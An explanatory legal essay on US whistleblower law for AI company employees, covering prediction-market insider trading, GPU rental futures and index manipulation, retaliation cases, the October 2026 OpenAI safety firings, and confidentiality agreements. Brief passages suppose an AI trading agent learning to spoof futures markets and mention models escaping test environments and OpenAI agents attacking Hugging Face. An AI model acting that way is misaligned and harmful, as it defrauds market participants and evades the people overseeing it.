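On a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if a particular event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who buys at 20 cents and is right makes 80 cents. Traders have bet on when an AI company will release its next model and on which company's model will top a public ranking, and some employees of those companies know the answer in advance.

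In February 2026, OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. It did not name the employee or describe the trades, and the CFTC is not known to have brought a case over them. OpenAI's shares are not listed, so its staff cannot use inside knowledge to trade them on a stock exchange, but anyone can bet on its launches on prediction markets.

Three months later, on May 27, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). The CFTC filed a civil complaint the same day. It was the first charge of insider trading on prediction markets against an employee of a public company.

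The case concerns Google's "Year in Search", an annual list of the most popular searches. Fortune (2026) reported that Spagnuolo allegedly looked up the 2025 results before Google published them, using an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" in red text at the top. Between October and December 2025, he allegedly traded at least 23 Polymarket contracts on the list under the name "AlphaRaccoon" and was almost always right. The authorities put his profit at about $1.2 million. The CFTC wants him to give up the money, pay a penalty and accept a trading ban, according to FX News Group's *CFTC charges Google employee with insider trading on Polymarket*.

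The CFTC alleges that Spagnuolo deceived Google, not the people who took the other side of his bets. Employees owe their employer a duty to keep its information confidential, and one who secretly trades on it defrauds the employer. Lawyers call this misappropriation. The Supreme Court accepted the theory for securities in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), and Gesmer notes that the CFTC adopted the same approach when it wrote Rule 180.1.

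The theory applies only to people who misuse someone else's information, and a company may generally trade on its own information. Commodities markets have always allowed this. For example, a grain company that knows the size of its own harvest can use futures to protect itself against a fall in the price. An AI developer that bet on its own launch date might break a platform's rules or deceive somebody in another way, but an employee could not assume that the bet was illegal insider trading.

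A tip about a colleague's bets would usually concern a wrong done to the company, not by it, but it would still be about a violation of the Commodity Exchange Act and could earn an award. A court can impose a penalty of up to three times the gain, so the penalty for trading on the scale alleged against Spagnuolo could easily exceed the program's $1 million threshold, while the penalty for a bet that won $20,000 almost certainly would not. Someone who instead told a manager at Google might be protected by section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley, because the alleged conduct is also wire fraud.

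Most AI company conduct that falls under commodities law has nothing to do with safety. If a manager approved a model's release without a required test, that alone would give the tester nothing to report to the CFTC. But if the manager had also bet $50,000 that the model would be out by the end of the month, the tester could report the bet, and the skipped test would be evidence of how the manager made sure of winning.

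### Whether a bet is a swap

On September 2, 2026, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the criminal charges. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), which relays a Wired report, sums up the defence in its headline. No ruling is known as of early December.

The CFTC treats the contracts as swaps. If they were only bets, commodities law might not cover them. The Act defines swaps to include contracts whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Spagnuolo can argue that nobody's business depends on which celebrity tops a list of searches. A contract on whether OpenAI will release a model by June fits the definition much better, since the date matters to its customers, competitors and investors. He could therefore win without the CFTC losing its authority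 over trades on AI launches.

Another case may produce an answer sooner. In April 2026, prosecutors charged a US Army Special Forces sergeant with using classified information to bet on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the sergeant's trial in New York was about to begin in December, and that whether the contracts were swaps was still to be decided there.

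Several states say that prediction markets, especially those on sports, are gambling businesses that need a state licence. The platforms reply that federal law puts their contracts under the CFTC alone. In 2025, a federal judge in New Jersey sided with Kalshi, while one in Maryland sided with the state. When the CFTC sued Spagnuolo, DeFi Rate's *CFTC Sues Google Employee Over Alleged Insider Trading on Polymarket* noted that courts were still questioning the agency's role. A ruling that states may also license sports betting would matter little to an AI employee with a tip, but a ruling that event contracts are not swaps could remove the tip's legal basis.

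The Act may also not cover trading abroad. Its rules on swaps apply there only in limited circumstances, such as when the activity has a direct and significant connection with US commerce. Spagnuolo lived in Switzerland, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* expect the case to help settle how far the Act extends to foreign trading. The answer will affect tips about colleagues in London or Zurich, where several American AI companies have large offices.

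### Computing power as a commodity

AI developers train and run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), and many rent these chips by the hour. Rental prices swing widely, and two companies can pay very different amounts for the same chip. In August 2026, CME Group (2026), which owns several of the largest US futures exchanges, announced two futures contracts, one based on the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip and the other on that of its newer B200. CME planned to open trading on October 5, if the CFTC had no objection.

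Each contract represents one month's rent for one chip. Suppose a developer expects to rent 1,000 H100s for a month next spring, and the price is $2.50 an hour. A month has about 730 hours, so the rent would come to roughly $1.8 million. If the price rises to $3, the developer pays about $365,000 more, but if it bought 1,000 contracts at $2.50, it gains about the same amount on them. The two sides settle in cash, according to an index of rental prices, so nobody delivers any chips.

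Silicon Data, the company that compiles the index, collects prices from cloud companies, data centres and private rental markets and converts them into a standard hourly rate, according to 杨's article in the Chinese financial press, *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. Anyone who can move that rate can make money on the futures.

Companies and traders could try to manipulate a chip rental price index in several ways. A company could send the index false prices. Two companies with the same owner could rent chips to each other at an inflated price, which would look like real demand. A trader could overpay for a few real rentals on a small online platform, losing a little on the rent to gain far more on the futures. A large supplier might hold back capacity.

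The CFTC shares these worries. On August 21, 2026, it published a request for comment on how exchanges should handle contracts on computing power, or "compute". An exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation" and must be able to monitor the market for abuse. Sidley's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* lists the agency's reasons for doubting that exchanges can easily meet these requirements. Companies negotiate most prices privately, a few providers own much of the capacity, and the value of an hour on a chip may vary by region and type of contract. The CFTC received more than 100 responses, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026).

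Trading did not begin on October 5. In September, the CFTC told CME that the product was novel or complex and extended its review by 45 days, to November 9 (정, *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기*, 2026). On November 4, CME agreed to wait at least another 60 days and asked in return that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract in the meantime. Trading will therefore start in 2027 at the earliest, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年*, 2026).

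The same report shows that market participants disagree about the indexes. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, told the CFTC that an index based on short-term rentals would probably attract manipulation, because so little money can move those prices. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that trading might move abroad if the United States had no market of its own. Both may be right. The trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data and also plans to trade the contracts that will settle against the company's index. This shows how close traders may be to the people who measure the price, though it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

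CME's rivals include Kalshi and Intercontinental Exchange, another large exchange group. In August, CME's chief executive complained that the CFTC was taking a long time over CME's contracts when Kalshi already offered something similar, according to *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026). In September, the Trump administration ordered Kalshi to withdraw its product on national security grounds, according to *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker* (Albergotti and Hoffman, 2026).

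Computing power may not already be a commodity in the legal sense, despite the CFTC's language. The agency calls it a scarce, capital-intensive commodity, according to the law firm Willkie (2026), and its chairman, Michael Selig, called compute "the commodity that will power the intelligence economy" in a statement published by Markets Media. But Sidley points out that the CFTC, in its request for comment, also asks how the legal definition should apply and what exactly the commodity would be. Renting a chip is a service, and the Act covers services on which futures contracts are traded now or "in the future". That phrase helps the CFTC's case, as do the My Big Coin decision and Kalshi's earlier product. No court is known to have decided the question, but the agency would probably win, and little doubt will remain once CME's contracts begin trading.

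### An employee who sees false prices go to an index

Suppose a private AI company rents out its spare H100s for $2.00 an hour. An employee who handles the invoices finds that a colleague is reporting the price to an index as $2.60. If the company's prices have a tenth of the weight in the index's average, the false figure raises the index by 6 cents.

If the company holds 50,000 futures contracts, each for a month's rent on one chip, its position covers 36.5 million hours of rental. An extra 6 cents an hour is worth about $2.2 million to the company, and the traders on the other side lose the same amount.

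If futures were trading, this would be a strong tip, because the invoices prove the report is false and the report tends to affect the price. The employee would also want evidence that the company knew the report was false, such as a message telling the colleague which number to send. Rule 180.1 exempts people who send wrong information to a price reporting service by mistake and in good faith, so one mistyped figure is not a violation, but a figure that is wrong every month, always in the direction that suits the company's position, is hard to explain as a mistake.

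The CFTC has often dealt with this kind of fraud. In the early 2000s, it penalised a series of energy companies whose traders had sent invented natural gas prices to price index publishers. In 2012, Barclays paid it $200 million over false submissions to Libor, an interest rate based on banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. Banks submitted figures that suited their trading positions, and a company that rents out GPUs could be tempted to do the same.

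In December 2026, before any CME contract trades, the same employee has a weaker case. The company might still have a reason to lie, since a lender that accepts chips as security for a loan may use rental prices to value them. The CFTC could sue over a false report even without a futures market, but the company would argue that GPU rental is not yet a commodity. The employee might have a stronger claim based on who relied on the reported price. If a bank did, the company may have committed bank fraud, and section 806 protects employees of reporting companies who report it. If an investor did, the employee can submit a tip to the SEC.

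A company that uses futures honestly does not break the law, so its employees have no violation to report, even if the practice may be unfair. A developer that knows it will soon rent 100,000 chips may buy contracts before the price goes up, for the same reason that the grain company may sell them before the harvest.

### Trading products sold with false claims about AI

Employees of AI companies may also know that a product for trading commodities doesn't do what its seller claims. The largest case involved Mirror Trading International, a South African company that said it traded currencies with a software "bot". The CFTC sued the company and its chief executive in 2022, alleging that they took in more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin, including from at least 23,000 people in the United States, and misappropriated nearly all of it. A federal court later ordered the chief executive to repay more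 than $1.7 billion and pay an equal penalty. In January 2024, the CFTC warned the public about sellers who promise that AI will produce unusually high returns.

Mirror Trading was an outright fraud, and few readers of an AI safety framework are likely to work for a company like it. A more realistic case is a respectable developer that sells an AI agent for trading futures and advertises that the agent made money in 11 of the last 12 months. A tester knows that the company ran the agent 40 times and published only the best result. Leaving this out makes the advertisement misleading to customers, who will use the agent to trade in markets that the CFTC supervises. The tester would have a good tip, although the company would probably argue that it sold software, not futures.

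A trading agent can also break the law without anyone lying to a customer. The Commodity Exchange Act forbids spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel. An agent trained to maximise profit might learn to spoof. That would itself be close to a violation, which is rare for dangerous model behaviour, but courts would have to decide whether software can "intend" anything. They could avoid that question if the agent's owners knew what it was doing and left it running. A tester who warned the owners and was ignored could report that to the CFTC.

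### Dangerous models outside the market

Most of what worries AI safety researchers has no connection to commodities markets. A developer doesn't cheat anyone in a futures market by building a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or that breaks out of its test environment. The developer can also skip every test it promised to run without violating the Commodity Exchange Act.

A lawyer could try to get around this by pointing to the sale of the model itself. Developers charge business customers by the token, a unit of text a few letters long. Sidley reports that the CFTC's request for comment mentions tokens as a possible basis for futures. If tokens became a commodity, selling access to a model would be a sale of a commodity in interstate commerce, and falsely telling customers that the model had passed a safety test might be fraud under Rule 180.1. The Ninth Circuit held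 in *CFTC v. Monex* (2019) that the agency can sue over fraud in such sales even if nobody manipulated a market.

The theory is untested and probably too ambitious. When the CFTC adopted Rule 180.1, it said it expected to apply the rule to conduct connected with futures, swaps or commodity prices, not to every dispute between a seller and a customer. A tester would be unwise to rely on this theory alone. The theory also requires that the developer lied, so it would not help if the developer had never mentioned the test to its customers.

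## Whom an employee must tell to be protected from retaliation

An employee with good evidence of a securities or commodities violation can still lose protection by telling the wrong person. At a listed company, Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee who tells only a manager. The SEC and CFTC programs protect only employees who went to the agency before the employer retaliated.

### Digital Realty v. Somers

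Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, a listed company that owns data centres, from 2010 to 2014. The company fired him after he told senior managers about possible securities violations, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. He had not told the SEC. He had also missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he sued under the SEC program's retaliation ban in section 21F.

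Somers did not meet section 21F's definition of a whistleblower, which requires a report to the SEC. He relied on a clause in the section's retaliation ban that covers disclosures "required or protected under" Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects reports to a supervisor. A 2011 SEC rule supported his position, but the appeals courts disagreed on the question. Covington's *In Digital Realty, the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018) lists a 2013 Fifth Circuit decision that required a report to the SEC, and later decisions by the Second and Ninth Circuits that did not.

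The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Somers on February 21, 2018. Justice Ginsburg wrote that when Congress defines a word in a statute, courts must follow the definition. The Court also relied on the program's purpose, which was to get people to tell the SEC what they know (Vanatko, 2018, *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*).

Somers objected that the clause he relied on would then have almost no use. Ginsburg replied that it would still protect employees who told both the SEC and a manager if the company punished them for telling the manager. She thought this might be common, because about 80 percent of the people who received SEC awards in 2016 had first reported inside their company. That figure excludes employees who told only a manager, whom the decision affects most.

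Stephen Kohn called the ruling "devastating" and estimated that it could hurt more than 90 percent of corporate fraud retaliation cases, according to the National Whistleblower Center. This is somewhat exaggerated for employees of listed companies. They can still use Sarbanes-Oxley if they told only a manager, but they lose Dodd-Frank's longer deadline, direct route to court and double back pay. The description is fair for employees of private companies, who usually cannot use Sarbanes-Oxley.

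The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had supported the narrow definition, arguing that a broad one would bring more expensive lawsuits and let employees bypass internal and administrative procedures. But Vanatko also reports other commentators' warning that the decision gives employees a reason to go straight to the SEC. The narrow definition may therefore not benefit a company that wants to hear about a skipped test before a regulator does.

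### Telling the SEC in writing, and in time

In 2020, the SEC rewrote its rule to fit the decision. Rule 21F-2(d), as published by FindLaw, requires the employee to have given the SEC information in writing before the retaliation. The employee must reasonably believe that the information relates to a possible securities violation. The act that the company retaliates against must be lawful, be connected with an activity that section 21F protects, and concern the same subject as the report to the SEC.

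A phone call to the SEC is therefore not enough. An email or letter should be enough, because protection from retaliation doesn't depend on following the procedure for awards. A tester who also wants an award, or the program's confidentiality protections, has to use the SEC's official form or online portal, so it makes sense to use one of those from the start. The SEC has stronger legal authority for requiring a written report than it had for its 2011 rule, because section 21F lets it decide how people must submit information.

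An employee may report to a manager first and still be protected, provided the employee reports to the SEC before the retaliation occurs. Suppose a tester at a listed developer tells a manager on Monday that the annual report describes a test nobody ran, then writes to the SEC on Wednesday. If the company fires the tester on Friday because of Monday's conversation, the SEC program's protection applies. If it fires the tester on Tuesday, Wednesday's letter comes too late. For awards, someone who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days keeps the earlier reporting date. The retaliation rule has no such grace period.

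At a private developer, even a timely letter to the SEC may not protect an employee from retaliation for complaining to a manager. The clause that Somers relied on depends mainly on Sarbanes-Oxley, which does not cover the company, as Patrick Egan found in his case against TradingScreen. If OpenAI fired a tester for complaining to a manager and didn't know about the tester's letter to the SEC, the tester would have trouble showing that the letter caused the dismissal. The tester could argue that the conversation was, in the rule's words, "in connection with" the report to the SEC, for example because its purpose was to check the facts before writing. That argument is reasonable, but too uncertain to rely on when a job is at stake.

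An anonymous tip makes retaliation less likely, but if the company retaliates anyway, the employee has to prove that someone there knew or suspected who sent it.

### Managers, federal agencies and Congress

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to a wider range of recipients: supervisors and investigators inside the company, federal agencies, and Congress. The report does not have to be in writing, so a phone call would count, although it would not under the SEC program. It would still be wise for the employee to send an email afterwards, since a manager may later remember the conversation differently.

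Telling a teammate who has no authority over the problem is not enough. Telling a state official is not enough either, because the section mentions only federal agencies. An employee who tells the California Attorney General about a breach of SB 53 must rely on state law for protection.

Journalists are not on the list either. Boeing fired two auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, in 2007 after they gave a Seattle newspaper information about weak controls over the company's computer systems. They argued that the law protected them because a newspaper story can bring a problem to the attention of Congress or a regulator. In 2011, the Ninth Circuit ruled against them because Congress had protected disclosures only to specific recipients and had left out the press. The decision binds federal courts in California, so a tester there who goes to a reporter first can't count on section 806,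 even if the story later leads to an SEC investigation.

### The CFTC's rules on internal reports

In May 2017, the CFTC amended its whistleblower rules and concluded that it could itself sue employers for retaliation. At the time, nine months before *Digital Realty*, the SEC still treated an internal report as enough to protect an employee from retaliation.

Any protection that the CFTC's 2017 rules offer to a person who has told only a manager is unlikely to survive that decision. The Supreme Court struck down the SEC's version because it contradicted the statute's definition of "whistleblower", and the CFTC's statute has the same definition. The CFTC could point out that the Court did not rule on the Commodity Exchange Act, but it would need to explain why the same words mean something different there.

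The CFTC's position is weaker than the SEC's was. Section 23 forbids retaliation for giving information to the CFTC and for helping with its investigations or cases, but it has no clause on disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects. An employee might discover that colleagues are sending false GPU rental prices to an index, tell the compliance department on Monday and the CFTC on Tuesday, and be fired on Thursday. If the company fired the employee because of Monday's report and did not know about Tuesday's, section 23 probably does not apply. An employee who discovers a commodities problem therefore has good reason to write to the CFTC before telling anyone at work. The false prices may also be wire fraud, in which case section 806 would protect the report to compliance if the company is listed.

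### How a claim proceeds

The table compares the three claims. All of them allow a court to order the employer to give the job back.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | SEC program | CFTC program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the employee files | Labor Department first | Federal court | Federal court |
| Deadline | 180 days after the retaliation, or after learning of it | Six years after the retaliation, or three years after learning the key facts, with a limit of ten years | Two years after the retaliation |
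| What the employee must prove about the cause | The report was a contributing factor | The employer acted because of a protected act | The employer acted because of a protected act |
| Back pay | Single, with interest | Double, with interest | Single, with interest |
| Other money | Legal costs and compensation for other harm | Legal costs | Legal costs and compensation for other harm |

A Sarbanes-Oxley claim starts with a complaint to OSHA, part of the Labor Department. Filing costs nothing and does not require a lawyer. If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated, it can order the employer to take the employee back while the case continues. Either side then has 30 days to ask for a hearing before one of the department's judges. The loser can appeal to the Administrative Review Board and then to a federal appeals court.

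Few employees have to go through all these stages. If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, and the employee did not cause the delay in bad faith, the employee can start over in federal court and ask for a jury trial.

Under the SEC program, the employee can sue in federal court immediately, unless a valid arbitration agreement prevents it. The deadline is longer but not entirely clear. The statute allows six years from the retaliation "or" three years from when the employee knew or should have known the important facts. Someone who has just lost a job usually knows those facts at once, so an employer might argue that the shorter period applies, and a cautious employee would sue within three years.

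The Dodd-Frank statutes also set no special test for proving why the employer acted. Courts have often borrowed the ordinary rules of employment law, under which the question is usually whether the employee would have kept the job if they had not made the report. Sarbanes-Oxley has a test that is easier to meet, so an employee who could use both laws may win under Sarbanes-Oxley but lose under Dodd-Frank on the same evidence.

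### Murray v. UBS and the contributing factor

The leading decision on the Sarbanes-Oxley test is the US Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research for UBS on bonds backed by commercial mortgages. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports were independent and reflected his own views. He said two leaders of the bank's trading desk pressed him to slant the reports in their favour, and he twice told his supervisor that this was "unethical" and "illegal". The supervisor eventually told him to write what the business wanted and then, a few months after giving him a very good review, recommended removing him. UBS fired him in February 2012.

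Murray complained to the Labor Department, waited 180 days without a final decision and went to court. He had to prove four things:

- he had made a protected report
- UBS knew about it
- UBS took action against him
- the report was a contributing factor in that action

If Murray succeeded, UBS had to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. UBS said a difficult market and a $2 billion trading loss in London had forced it to cut jobs. In 2017, the jury found for Murray, and the court awarded him $903,300 plus $1.769 million in legal fees and costs.

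The Second Circuit threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed on February 8, 2024. Justice Sotomayor wrote that an employer breaks the law if it treats someone worse because of a protected report, even without ill will. A manager who likes the tester can therefore still break the law by removing them because the team is easier to run without someone who keeps raising problems.

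But the decision left open what "contributing factor" means. The trial judge had told the jury that a report was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three judges held, over Judge Pérez's dissent, that this instruction was too broad and that the report must actually have helped to cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before it fires a whistleblower. The report affects how the dismissal happens but may not contribute to the decision.

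Murray lost his verdict a second time. In his petition to the Supreme Court, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), he argued that eight other circuits used the wording that the Second Circuit had rejected. The Court declined to hear the case on November 24, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). Summaries in Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* (2026) report that a judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026, and that the parties settled and the judge dismissed the case in March. The dispute lasted 14 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026).

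The disagreement makes a tester's case somewhat easier in California than in New York. The Second Circuit's list of decisions using the broader wording includes a 2019 case in which the Ninth Circuit applied it under a railroad safety statute. The difference will matter mostly in close cases. In many others, the employee will rely on the same kind of evidence as Murray did, such as a dismissal soon after the report and a good review shortly before it. The employer will look for a reason that would have led it to dismiss anyone. A developer that dismisses a tester during layoffs should expect a jury to ask whether people with similar reviews kept their jobs.

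### What the same dismissal is worth under each law

A tester at a listed developer earns $300,000 a year. On March 1, 2027, the tester tells a manager that the annual report misdescribes a safety test, and sends the same information to the SEC in writing on March 15. On April 1, the company fires the tester for telling the manager.

The tester has until September 28, 2027, to complain to the Labor Department. If the tester files on June 1 and the department has not made a final decision by November 28, the tester can move the claim to federal court. The tester can sue under the SEC program starting the day after being fired, and the cautious deadline for that suit is April 1, 2030.

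After a year without work, the tester finds a job that pays $200,000. When a court rules for the tester on April 1, 2029, the tester has lost $300,000 in pay in the first year and $100,000 in the second. Sarbanes-Oxley provides $400,000 and the SEC program $800,000, both with interest. The tester can bring both claims but cannot collect the same lost pay twice. Without the March 15 letter, the tester would get only the $400,000 award.

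Double back pay isn't always the larger sum, because AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares. Suppose the dismissal also cost the tester $1 million in shares that would have vested during those two years. Sarbanes-Oxley entitles an employee to whatever is necessary to make them "whole", so a court could add the shares and award $1.4 million, and it might also award compensation for distress or a damaged reputation. The SEC program doubles only "back pay", so the total would be $2.8 million if the court counts the shares as pay and $800,000 if it does not. The tester's lawyer would want to plead both laws, which is possible only if the tester wrote to the SEC in time.

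### Employees of private developers

If the same tester worked for OpenAI and told only a manager, neither law would protect the tester from retaliation, unless Sarbanes-Oxley applied through its narrow coverage of contractors for listed companies. Sarbanes-Oxley would not otherwise cover the employer, and the SEC program would not cover a report made only to a manager. The size of the fraud and the quality of the evidence would make no difference.

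Section 1107 of Sarbanes-Oxley makes it a crime to deliberately harm someone, including by interfering with their job, in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones. Only prosecutors can enforce it, and they rarely do. It also does not protect employees who tell only a manager, because a manager is not a law enforcement officer.

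An employee of a private developer who believes the company is deceiving its investors is therefore safer writing to the SEC before raising the matter at work, or at least on the same day. The drawback is that the employee reports colleagues to a federal agency before hearing their explanation, which may be a good one. Californian employees can often avoid this problem because section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects internal reports. Employees in states without such a law have to choose between being fair to their colleagues and protecting themselves.

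### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute is partly about their contacts with outside organisations that study the safety of AI models. None of the three federal programs lists such organisations as recipients of a report.

OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had fired the researchers for breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). After the researchers published a letter about their dismissal on October 8, OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found clear violations. It called the violations a "breach of trust" and said that the firings "were not about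 safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It gave no further details.

The researchers deny doing anything outside their jobs. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator of AI models that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said the company told him the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other AI companies on a commitment to keep the reasoning of AI models open to monitoring. Koch and his co-writers, who are critical of OpenAI, report that he said the company no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

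OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research, were set to delete messages automatically (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). This setting could hide a leak, but many people use it as an ordinary precaution. Because of it, neither side may be able to produce a full record of what the researchers said.

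In their October 29 letter, the House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They gave the company until November 13 to answer 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired other people for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. A company does not have to answer a letter from individual members of Congress, but a court would ask largely the same questions.

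### How the law would treat the three researchers

On the facts made public in October, the three would have difficulty qualifying as whistleblowers under any federal program. The members of Congress described them as whistleblowers, but that does not give them the legal status.

A claim under section 806 would probably fail because OpenAI is not a reporting company. At a listed developer, the researchers would still have needed to report one of the section's six subjects to a recipient on its list. METR is not a federal agency or part of Congress, but an employee in Korbak's position could argue that an evaluator whom the company has asked to investigate an incident is a person "working for the employer" with authority to investigate. The wording could support this argument, at least where the evaluator has a contract with the company, but independent evaluators' insistence that they do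 not work for the companies they examine would weaken it. A private chat with a researcher at another organisation, outside any investigation the company had arranged, would not fit the wording.

Under the SEC program, each researcher would have to show that they wrote to the SEC about a possible securities violation before the dismissal, and that OpenAI fired them because of a protected act. Press accounts describe contacts with safety organisations, not the SEC, but tips are confidential, so outsiders cannot rule out a tip to the SEC. The CFTC program would require a report to that agency about fraud or manipulation in the markets it regulates, and nothing in the dispute concerns either.

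State law offers more protection, but not for conversations with evaluators. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, wrote that California's protection does not extend to disclosures to "private third parties or the press". He knew of no law that covers disclosures to outside safety organisations, and he thought there probably should not be one. Nolan, who quotes him, agrees that the three dismissed employees would probably not qualify for protection, based on what was then known. Bullock added that the lack of protection did not make the dismissals right, and that he would withhold judgment until more facts came out.

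The analysis could change if any of the three had also warned someone inside OpenAI about a breach of law. California uses the same contributing-factor test as Sarbanes-Oxley, so that person would need to show that the warning contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired anyone who handled information the same way. Its treatment of other employees who broke the same policies would be important evidence.

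The three still had time to bring a claim in early December 2026. The 180-day deadline for a section 806 complaint would fall around March 30, 2027, and the deadlines for a suit under the SEC program or section 1102.5 are years away. The Labor Department does not announce complaints when it receives them, so one could be pending without the public knowing.

There is a reasonable case for adding evaluators to the list of protected recipients. They often understand a skipped test better than the SEC would, and companies have begun to give them access. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic said in September that it would let outside evaluators check its safety practices. Evaluators can learn little from employees who fear being fired for a frank answer. The researchers said the dismissals, and what OpenAI said about them, had already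 made colleagues less willing to speak freely.

Bullock's doubt is also reasonable. Anyone can found an AI safety organisation, and a private group does not have a government agency's legal duties to protect what it learns. If the law protected disclosures to every such group, an employee could pass on details of a company's security to people who have no means of keeping them safe. A narrower rule could protect truthful answers about the subject of an evaluation, given to an evaluator whom the company or the government has appointed. It would cover much of what Korbak says he was doing and leave companies free to forbid other disclosures. Neither current federal law nor S. 1792, the AI whistleblower bill in the Senate, contains such a rule.

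### A resignation at Anthropic

In September 2026, a researcher who had just left Anthropic said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", as Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. A senior colleague publicly agreed. CBS News covered the OpenAI dispute in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) and has also referred to testimony by an "Anthropic whistleblower", who is probably the same researcher.

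The researcher resigned, and the retaliation bans cover what an employer does to an employee. A resignation counts as a dismissal only if the employer made the job intolerable, and nothing in the reports indicates that it did. Anthropic was also still private in September, and even a sincere warning that AI could kill everyone is not an allegation of fraud.

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley can protect an employee who reports to a committee of Congress, but the SEC and CFTC programs do not treat a report to Congress as a report to the agency. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so an employee who tells a congressional committee that the company has misled its shareholders about a safety test can rely on section 806, but an employee who tells the committee only that the model is dangerous cannot.

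## What confidentiality agreements can and cannot forbid

Most employees of AI companies sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and many sign another when they leave. These agreements often cover the facts a whistleblower would report, such as a test result or an email approving a release. A company can lawfully use them to keep most of this information from journalists, competitors and the public, but not to stop someone from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation or the CFTC about a possible commodities violation.

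### The rule against impeding a report

Under SEC Rule 21F-17(a) (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*), "no person may take any action to impede" someone from contacting the agency's staff directly about a possible violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

The rule's phrase "no person" covers private companies as well as listed ones. The rule also protects people who are not employees, such as clients. In 2024, a unit of JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $18 million over confidentiality agreements with its clients, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024). The main exception is that a company's lawyers must usually still keep their client's secrets. If an employee contacts the SEC first, another part of the rule lets SEC staff talk to that employee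 without asking the company's lawyers for consent.

The CFTC adopted a nearly identical ban, Rule 165.19(b), in 2017. The rule also forbids using an arbitration agreement to keep someone from contacting the agency, according to the text in FindLaw's *Nonenforceability of certain provisions waiving rights and remedies*.

### Clauses that have led to penalties

The SEC brought its first case over a confidentiality agreement in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. Witnesses in KBR's internal investigations had to sign a statement that they could lose their jobs for discussing the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC (2015) did not know of anyone the statement had stopped from reporting, but thought the threat alone could discourage people.

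A duty to notify the company causes a similar problem. Activision Blizzard's exit agreements required former employees to tell the company if the SEC asked them for information, according to the SEC's *Activision Blizzard to Pay $35 Million for Failing to Maintain Disclosure Controls* (2023). An employee who must give this notice can't help the agency anonymously.

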